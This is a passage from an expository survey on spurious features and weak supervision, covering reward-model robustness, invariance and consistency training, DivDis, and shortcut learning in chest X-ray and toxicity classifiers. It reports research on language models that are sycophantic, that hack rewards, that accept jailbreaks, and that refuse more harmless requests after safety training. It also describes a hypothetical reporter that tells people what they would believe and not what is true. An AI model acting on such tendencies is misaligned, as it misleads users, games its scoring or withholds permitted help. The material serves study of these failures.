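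Later methods use edits differently or not at all. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to change an answer's formatting, tone or wordiness, and gives a preference pair less weight in training if these changes greatly alter the model's preference. The edited answers need no labels because they are never used as training examples. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model. But giving misleading pairs less weight helps only if other pairs support the core feature, and the covered data may not contain such pairs.

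In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as Crome never measure how well an answer reflects the request. Their own method trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the request from the answer, and uses the reconstruction error to train the reward model. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 86.8% on RewardBench, compared with 85.9% for RRM, but it scored slightly lower on safety than a model trained the ordinary way, because a proper refusal can look off-topic.

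Better benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a reward model will resist exploits when another model trains against it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) argues that avoiding exploits with reward models alone is hard, if not impossible. It adds penalties that change as new exploits appear.

### Who can write and label the edits

In the film review experiments and in Crome, people or a capable language model supplied the edits and their labels. A weak teacher may be unable to supply either. Suppose the only labels come from the rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". If an editor swaps one word for the other, the rule labels the new review correctly, but the edit changes only the feature that the rule already uses. In the linear example, edits like this moved all the weight to wording and none to the audience's reaction. An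 uncovered review may contain only that reaction, so such edits could reduce the coverage expansion they were meant to improve. The rule would also mislabel an edit such as "not an incredible film".

Genre edits are easier to use because the edited review can keep its original pseudolabel. If every covered review appears once in each genre with the same pseudolabel, genre no longer predicts that label, even where the label is wrong. The teacher's mistakes remain, but they no longer favour the genre rule. A developer could also penalize the student when its output changes with genre. Both approaches require someone to know that genre is irrelevant, and neither corrects for salient features that people haven't noticed.

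Relevance can also depend on the question. A user's age may matter for medical advice but not for help with a spreadsheet. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents about 2,500 pairs of prompts, each labelled by whether demographic information should affect a correct response. The labelling required a policy developed with domain experts.

Software can help find candidate features. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that looks for spurious patterns in text classifiers and removes them while preserving the true label. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose features that a reward model rewards. They test each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even the best version's proposals passed both tests only 48% of the time. Passing shows that the reward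 model responds to the feature, but someone still has to judge whether it should.

Language models are imperfect editors too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when asked to change something else. It also left an edit to a film review incomplete, changing "worst movie" to "best movie" but keeping the reviewer's rating of 2. To measure a reward model, the researchers rewrite each answer twice, so that both versions they compare contain the editor's unintended changes. The effects of these changes cancel if the changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the intended change. Rewriting twice wouldn't repair the film review, where the editor failed to change part of the core feature.

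The risk is greatest if the student writes its own edits. Suppose a student that relies on genre is asked to make the favourable action-film review negative. It might turn the film into a romantic comedy, keep the praise and label the result negative. In the two-feature classifier, opinion is still +1, but genre and the label are now −1. Training on the original and this edit moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0 on opinion and 1 on genre, the opposite of the intended correction. A separate model that shares the student's learned similarity could make the same mistake, and would probably approve the edit if used as a checker.

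How often this happens is unclear. A pretrained model may understand an instruction to reverse an opinion even if a classifier built from it relies on genre. But Canavan and colleagues found that models told to judge factual correctness often followed political leaning instead. Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to edit descriptions of people, houses and patients so that the models' own predictions would change. On the income task, the edits worked 97% of the time on average, but were often far larger than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, the models succeeded only 36% of the time. Even a successful edit shows only what changes the model's answer, which may not change the true label.

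When Srivastava and colleagues used a less capable editor, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, Crome still raised average RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 85.2%. But this editor was three times the size of the reward model, so the result doesn't show that a student can correct itself or be corrected by a weaker model.

A weak teacher may find it more practical to make an answer worse than to make it better. A person who cannot tell whether a long program is safe can still insert a known security flaw. The original should be better than the edited version, even if the original has other flaws, so the comparison has a reliable label. However, the student learns only about flaws that people know how to write. If the program's real flaw is a different kind, these edits may teach the student to ignore it, just as the wording edits removed the weight on the audience's reaction.

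## Invariance training and labels where rival features disagree

Correcting a student with edited reviews requires someone to write the edits. Invariance training can avoid the need for edits by penalizing a model when its output, or the reliability of the features it uses, changes with something that should not matter. Another approach is to train several models that agree on the covered inputs and disagree elsewhere, then label a few of the inputs where they disagree.

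### Two environments with different spurious links

Suppose genre matches opinion in 80% of the reviews on one website and 90% on another, while wording predicts opinion equally well on both. Keeping the two sets of reviews separate shows that the link with genre is unstable, which pooling them would hide.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a training method on this idea. They call each separately collected part of the data an environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the inputs for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. The practical version minimizes

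sum over environments e of [R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)²]

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and the number w multiplies all the classifier's scores. The derivative at w = 1 is zero if making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

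A classifier that uses only colour has the lowest average loss when it is 85% confident. This is too confident for one environment and not confident enough for the other, so its penalty, the sum of the squared derivatives, is about 0.015. A classifier that uses only shape can be 75% confident, which is right for both environments, so it incurs no penalty. Its loss is higher, at 0.56 per environment compared with 0.42, so it has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 20.

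In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the pooled data, reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, respectively. A network given the digits in grey reached 73.0% in the test environment, so IRM removed most of the reliance on colour.

With a weak teacher, R_e measures disagreement with pseudolabels. The word "incredible" predicts these pseudolabels equally well on every website, so the IRM objective does not push the model to discard it. At best, IRM can remove a feature such as genre, and only if the environments differ in how strongly that feature predicts the label.

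### Too few environments

Two environments may not be enough if there are several spurious features. The table gives invented average scores for favourable reviews. Hostile reviews have the same scores with the opposite sign, and every feature is equally noisy.

| | Opinion | Genre | Length | Genre plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Website B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| New website | 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

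Genre and length are each unstable, but their sum predicts the label equally well on both training websites, so IRM does not penalize it. The sum also predicts the label better than opinion does on those websites, even with the extra noise from adding two features (4/√2 is about 2.8). It is usually wrong on the new website. A third training website would normally show that this sum and every other combination of the two features are unstable.

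Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove a general version of this result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). If the inputs are a linear mixture of core and spurious features, IRM finds the intended rule when there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on spurious features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the intended rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, so more examples from the same environments would not help.

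If the mixture is nonlinear, they show that some classifier nearly minimizes IRM's objective and almost matches the intended rule on the training data, but behaves like an ordinary classifier in a sufficiently different environment. They don't show that training will find this classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee also requires many environments, although they report that two were often enough in their experiments.

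Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) raise a more practical objection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine training methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images from several sources, training 45,900 networks and giving every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best results then known. On PACS, for example, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on unseen sources, compared with an earlier best of 84.5%.

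They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. This matters for λ because a developer who tuned it for accuracy in the coloured-digit training environments would turn the penalty off. Ordinary training scored about 17 points higher than IRM there.

However, most of these collections are a weak test of IRM's central idea. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in the coloured digits, changing the source alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. The comparison is good evidence against expecting a general improvement from IRM, but weaker evidence about cases where the strength of a spurious link is known to vary.

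### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses more information, because the developer marks the group of every training example. Training then minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this is not enough for a large network, which can fit every training example and so has almost no loss left in any group. They had to prevent a perfect fit by heavily penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

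| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO stops a model from relying on colour only if the groups separate the examples where colour misleads from the rest, so someone has to know that colour is the problem. If the groups are the two training environments of coloured digits, the model still relies on colour rather than shape, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in both environments and shape is right 75% of the time.

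Pseudolabels can also make group DRO concentrate on fitting the teacher's mistakes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 romantic-comedy reviews are hostile and 50 are favourable, and the teacher mislabels 10% of each. It then gives positive labels to 45 favourable reviews and 95 hostile ones. About two thirds of the group "romantic comedy, positive" is mislabelled, and group DRO would concentrate on fitting that group. Group DRO also leaves out any group that the teacher never labels.

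### The same answer with and without a cue

Language models often adopt a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, a behavior called sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat this as a failure of invariance. They start with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and make a wrapped version by adding an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. They train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one. The training data doesn't need to include correct answers, because the model's own response to the clean prompt serves as the pseudolabel.

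One version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to produce the text of its clean response. The other, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model's internal vectors on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean prompt, over the text that both prompts share at the end. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

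| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on unaltered questions changed by less than three points in every case. The gains were large for the Gemma models and small for Gemini, which had been the least sycophantic to begin with.

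Consistency training cannot correct a mistake that the model also makes on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their experiments on harmful requests they kept only prompts that the model had originally refused. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency methods reliably suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but amplified sycophancy. The proposed explanation is that sycophancy was already consistent. On identical prompts, a small and a large model's answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

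### Invariance to a feature that matters

Invariance training spreads labels across a true boundary if the correct label depends on the feature it removes. For example, "terrifying" is praise for a horror film but a complaint about a film for small children. Suppose the teacher labels "a terrifying horror film" positive and abstains on children's films. If the developer penalizes any change in the student's output when the genre changes, the student learns to call "a terrifying children's film" positive too. Without the penalty, it might have used what it learned in pretraining to label that phrase correctly.

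More labels cannot fix the error while the penalty forces the student to give the same label to two reviews whose true labels differ, because it will get at least one of them wrong. If 10% of reviews belong to such pairs, the student's overall error is at least 5%. In terms of the error bounds, the developer has put two reviews from different classes in the same neighbourhood.

Irpan and colleagues' experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) may show something similar. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered, among those that merely looked harmful, also fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. The researchers attribute part of this drop to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding harmless examples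 to the training data would reduce it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a more direct test in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied BCT, ACT and two other forms of consistency training to a Gemma and a Llama model. On questions that the models answered wrongly on their own, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less, and the fall for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the fall for wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount suggestions without learning to tell which were correct.

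This was a reasonable lesson from the training data, where about 80% of the suggestions were wrong, but it would be a poor rule for a model whose users are usually right. Gupta and colleagues tried making BCT's target depend on whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the protection against wrong suggestions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a newer method whose sycophancy training pairs contain only wrong suggestions, so those pairs never reward accepting a right one.

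The invariance was also narrower than intended. In training, all the suggestions came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put suggestions at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong ones, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. Another method, which uses reinforcement learning, depended much less on position in Llama.

### Trusting a teacher whose answers stay the same

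Invariance can also help a developer decide which of a teacher's labels to trust. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, use it in distillation from a large teacher to a small student. Their method, invariance-weighted distillation, has four steps:

1. A language model writes five paraphrases of each training text, changing features such as sentence length and vocabulary but keeping the meaning.
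2. The teacher labels all six versions. The average disagreement between pairs of its answers is D.
3. The text receives a weight of exp(−D/τ), where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a D of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.61.
4. The student trains on all six versions, imitating the teacher in proportion to the weight. It also learns from true labels, which this method requires.

Kannangara and Dutta prove that the weighting reduces the share of the student's training signal that comes from spurious features. The proof assumes that the spurious part of the teacher's answers averages to zero across versions, is independent between texts, and has a size unrelated to how far the student is from the answer it should learn. It also assumes that the student can adjust its answers equally easily in every direction.

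The assumption about averages excludes the most worrying case. Paraphrasing does not change a film's genre, so a teacher that relies on genre gives all six versions the same label. D is then zero, and the wrong label receives full weight. The method can detect a teacher whose labels vary erratically with wording, but not one that consistently relies on a feature the paraphrases preserve.

In experiments with two families of models, the method had the highest score in 15 of 16 tests on unfamiliar data. Most of the gain came from the paraphrases rather than the weights. On question answering, the full method beat ordinary distillation by an average of 14.9 points on unfamiliar data, and training on the paraphrases without weights gained 14.5 of those points. On natural language inference, the full method gained 4.3 points and the paraphrases alone gained 2.6. Over all 16 tests, the weights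 added about 1.6 points. On familiar data, however, the score on one question-answering collection fell from 70.6 to 51.4 for one student and from 75.5 to 48.8 for the other.

### Two models that disagree where it matters

All these methods try to choose the right rule during training, even when two rules fit the covered labels equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead learn both rules and then ask for more information. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

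1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads. Each head gives its own label to every input.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the covered inputs.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled inputs from the region where the model will be used.
4. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, and obtain true labels for the top few.
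5. Keep the head that gets most of those labels right.

The training loss is

sum of L_label(i) + λ₁ × sum of I(i, j) + λ₂ × sum of L_balance(i)

L_label is the usual loss for head i on the covered inputs. I(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The optional term L_balance keeps a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label by comparing its mix of labels with an expected one.

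Training heads to make independent predictions works better than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another uses the same feature. The table shows the mutual information between two heads' predictions on uncovered reviews with equal numbers of each opinion and each genre.

| What the heads use | How often they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both use opinion | 100% | 0.69 |
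| One uses opinion, the other reverses it | 0% | 0.69 |
| Opinion and genre, which are unrelated | 50% | 0 |
| Opinion and genre, which match in 80% of reviews | 80% | 0.19 |

The last row shows that the intended pair of rules does not minimize the loss if genre and opinion are still correlated in the uncovered reviews. Training may then move the heads towards other rules. The unlabelled data therefore need to contain plenty of minority examples, although nobody has to identify them.

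Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with every minority image removed from the training set, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 47.1% for group DRO, which had no minority group to train on. However, DivDis also used unlabelled images and 16 extra labels that those methods did not. In a fairer comparison, two other methods also received extra labels; one added them to the training set and the other used them to retrain the last layer. DivDis did better with four labels than either did with 128.

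The step that makes the heads independent was essential. When Lee and colleagues instead trained two networks separately and used the extra labels to choose between them, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned much the same rule.

DivDis was less successful on the standard version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that an initial model gets wrong, reached 81.1%, but it needed validation data with group labels to do so. When the researchers tuned both methods by average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

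### How many labels the choice requires

Suppose that only two hypotheses fit the covered reviews, "go by opinion" and "go by genre", and that one of them is exactly right. They predict opposite labels for a hostile review of an action film, so one reliable label for that review is enough to show which is right. Thousands of covered reviews can't show this, because both hypotheses fit them all.

With more hypotheses, the number of labels needed depends on how they disagree. Eight hypotheses need only three labels if each disputed input splits the remaining ones evenly, but may need seven if each label eliminates just one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a related strategy for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. At each step, the strategy selects the label that would eliminate the most shortcuts still consistent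 with the data. It typically needs few labels if the shortcuts disagree in varied ways, but has no worst-case guarantee.

Real heads learn their rules imperfectly, so a single label can favor the wrong head. If the better of two heads is right on 80% of disputed inputs, one label identifies it 80% of the time, five labels about 94% of the time, and 16 labels more than 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that one label was enough on pictures that pair a handwritten digit with a vehicle, while random selection needed about 32.

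They also prove a bound for randomly chosen labels. To pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 × (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a gap of 0.3 and 95% confidence, this gives 98 labels. The number of labels grows only slowly with the number of heads, but quickly as the heads become more similar in accuracy.

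### When the extra labels do not help

The true rule may not be among the hypotheses. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues combined four small pictures into each image, and each picture predicted the label perfectly in training. They then tested whether any head had learned each picture. With two heads, the best accuracy was 98.1% for the easiest picture but 51.5% for the hardest, barely better than guessing. Four heads raised accuracy on the hardest picture only to 53.4%, although a network trained on that picture could reach 68.7%. If the hardest picture had been the core feature, extra labels could not have produced a good classifier from these heads.

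The labels might not reveal the problem. Suppose one head classifies by genre and the other by length, and neither feature is related to opinion in the uncovered reviews. Each head is then right half of the time. Since exactly one of them is right on any disputed review, one will usually look better by chance. With 16 labels, the better-scoring head gets at least 10 right about 45% of the time. The heads also agree on half of the uncovered reviews and are wrong about half of those, but a procedure that labels only disputed reviews misses these errors. Using some of the labels on random uncovered reviews would expose them.

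A different problem arises if nobody can label the disputed inputs. These inputs lie outside the teacher's coverage, because otherwise the covered labels would already have decided between the hypotheses. Forcing the teacher to label them can make matters worse. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, with random errors, and the better head is right on 80% of disputed inputs, a single label favours that head only 62% of the time. If the teacher labels by genre, its labels will select the genre head, and adding more labels will make the wrong choice more certain.

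A person can settle a disputed film review by reading it, but people cannot settle the disputed cases in Christiano and colleagues' example of the diamond in the vault. There, the reporter that tells the truth and the one that says what people would conclude disagree only when people are fooled, so a human label on a disputed case supports the wrong reporter. A developer could still treat disagreement as a warning and withhold the answer. This avoids some errors, but it gives up coverage expansion on the inputs where the two reporters differ.

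## Wrong similarity in medical and content-moderation data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the misleading feature or chose a dataset because they knew it had one. Hospital images and online comments contain misleading features that nobody planted. Researchers found several of them only after classifiers had scored well on ordinary tests.

### Collapsed lungs and the drains that treat them

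Hospital X-rays come with radiologists' written reports rather than labels for training a classifier. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), come from software that searches the reports for 14 findings. This software is a weak teacher that doesn't use the images. It labels every X-ray in the collection, so the closest thing to uncovered inputs is X-rays from other hospitals.

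One of the 14 findings is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray and usually occurs with the label, but it is a sign of treatment rather than disease. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

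Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a standard image network trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked which test cases had drains so the researchers could score cases with and without drains separately. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

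| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because, if all three AUCs used the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall figure would be about 0.91 instead of 0.87.

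The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because cases without drains may be harder to see. In the same paper, a hip-fracture classifier with no known shortcut detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. In two X-ray collections, classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when the image contained a drain, both in patients labeled positive and in those labeled negative. The difficulty of cases without drains could not explain the higher confidence in patients labeled negative.

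### Drains in newer models

Newer medical models learn from X-rays paired with reports. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them by checking whether an image's vector was closer to the vector for "Chest Pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings". Five models did better on cases with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another collection, so it is a weak counterexample.

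Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a linear classifier on the vectors of one of these models. Its AUC was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among patients without. This gap is much smaller, but it comes from a different comparison. A classifier that relied only on drains would score 0.5 in both groups, because drain status is the same for everyone within a group. The classifier must therefore use something besides drains, but it may also use drains.

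The drain labels are also doubtful. Annotators had marked drains only in images with a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network on those marks and used it to label the other images. This is itself an attempt at coverage expansion. The network labeled 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as containing a drain, which seems implausibly high. It also missed a drain in three of the five problematic images that Pedersen and colleagues show.

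A model's explanation of its answer can reveal the shortcut. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case where the model reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and, when asked for evidence, cited a chest drain. This is only one case, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Cues from the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network. Software had again extracted the training labels from reports. By these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

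A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined score was high partly because the hospital predicts the label. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

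To test whether networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues selected sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital but kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
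| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the networks scored higher on familiar hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is consistent with the networks relying on the hospital. This part was a designed experiment in which the researchers chose the pneumonia rates, but the cues identifying each hospital were already in the images.

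Training on data from both hospitals may still have helped, even though the network's score on those hospitals was misleading. In Indiana, the network trained on all the data from both scored higher than networks trained on data from the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756).

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images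 also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Maps of the image regions that most affected the networks' predictions often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between sources. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by an even larger factor for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an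 effect. The swapped images are counterfactual examples, used here to diagnose a model instead of to train it.

### Two machines of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and builds a picture from the sound waves the tissue gives off. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied images of the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease. The images came from two machines of the same model. Even after the researchers corrected known faults in the images, a network could tell the machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. With an image patch only 3 millimetres across, the AUC was still 0.98. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

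In the original data, the machine used for a scan barely predicted disease, because 55% of the people scanned on one machine and 49% of those scanned on the other were ill. Bender and colleagues therefore selected training sets in which the machine and the disease were correlated. Networks trained on a correlation of 0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. Networks trained without a correlation did about equally well on all the test sets.

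Some bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. If half of the people are ill and each machine scans half of the people, 62.5% of those scanned on one machine are ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. Differences of this size could easily arise when hospitals pool their data. But the researchers created the correlation, so the experiment doesn't show how often such correlations occur in real data. The two machines were also different versions of the model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

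### Harmless comments that classifiers call toxic

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) examined one trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because words for some groups appeared disproportionately often in the toxic training comments. They measured the problem with artificial test sentences containing such words. The classifier could have made this mistake even if every training label had been right, as with the student that learned genre.

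With dialect, some of the labels are probably wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A student that copied the original annotators perfectly would therefore repeat their mistakes.

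Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). But *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that the annotators' own race did not affect their ratings of these posts.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, attribute the errors to biased labels and to models' tendency to amplify that bias. They trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on dialect. This substantially reduced the share of harmless tweets in African American English that it classified as toxic. Its measured performance changed little, although the test labels may share the annotators' bias.

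The 2026 review also describes racial bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. But the studies it draws on for dialect and identity terms date from 2018 to 2022, so they are weak evidence about moderation by current language models.

### What different checks can miss

Testing at another hospital exposed the pneumonia and COVID-19 errors, but it works only if the misleading cue changes between hospitals. Doctors everywhere use chest drains, so a classifier that looks for them could do well at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could keep part of its score by using those cues.

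Relabelling a subgroup can catch such errors, but someone first has to suspect the right subgroup. A network had already separated Mount Sinai's emergency department X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, but Zech and colleagues did not notice that the emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours until they inspected the images.

Software can help find subgroups where a model makes more errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by their vectors and compared the groups' error rates. In the high-error group, 17% of cases had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods may fail because training encourages networks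 to discard irrelevant variation, so the cause of an error may not appear in their vectors.

A developer can also check the data before training a classifier. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives each recorded attribute two scores, which resemble the predictivity and availability of a feature:

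- Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label.
- Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input. If the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT trains this model separately for each label, so that signs of the disease don't give the attribute away.

The table shows some of the scores for 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task is to identify malignant ones.

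| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height have nothing to do with cancer, but they may indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. An audit limited to patient characteristics would have missed both. G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In a task about stigmatizing language in medical records, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three kinds of language.

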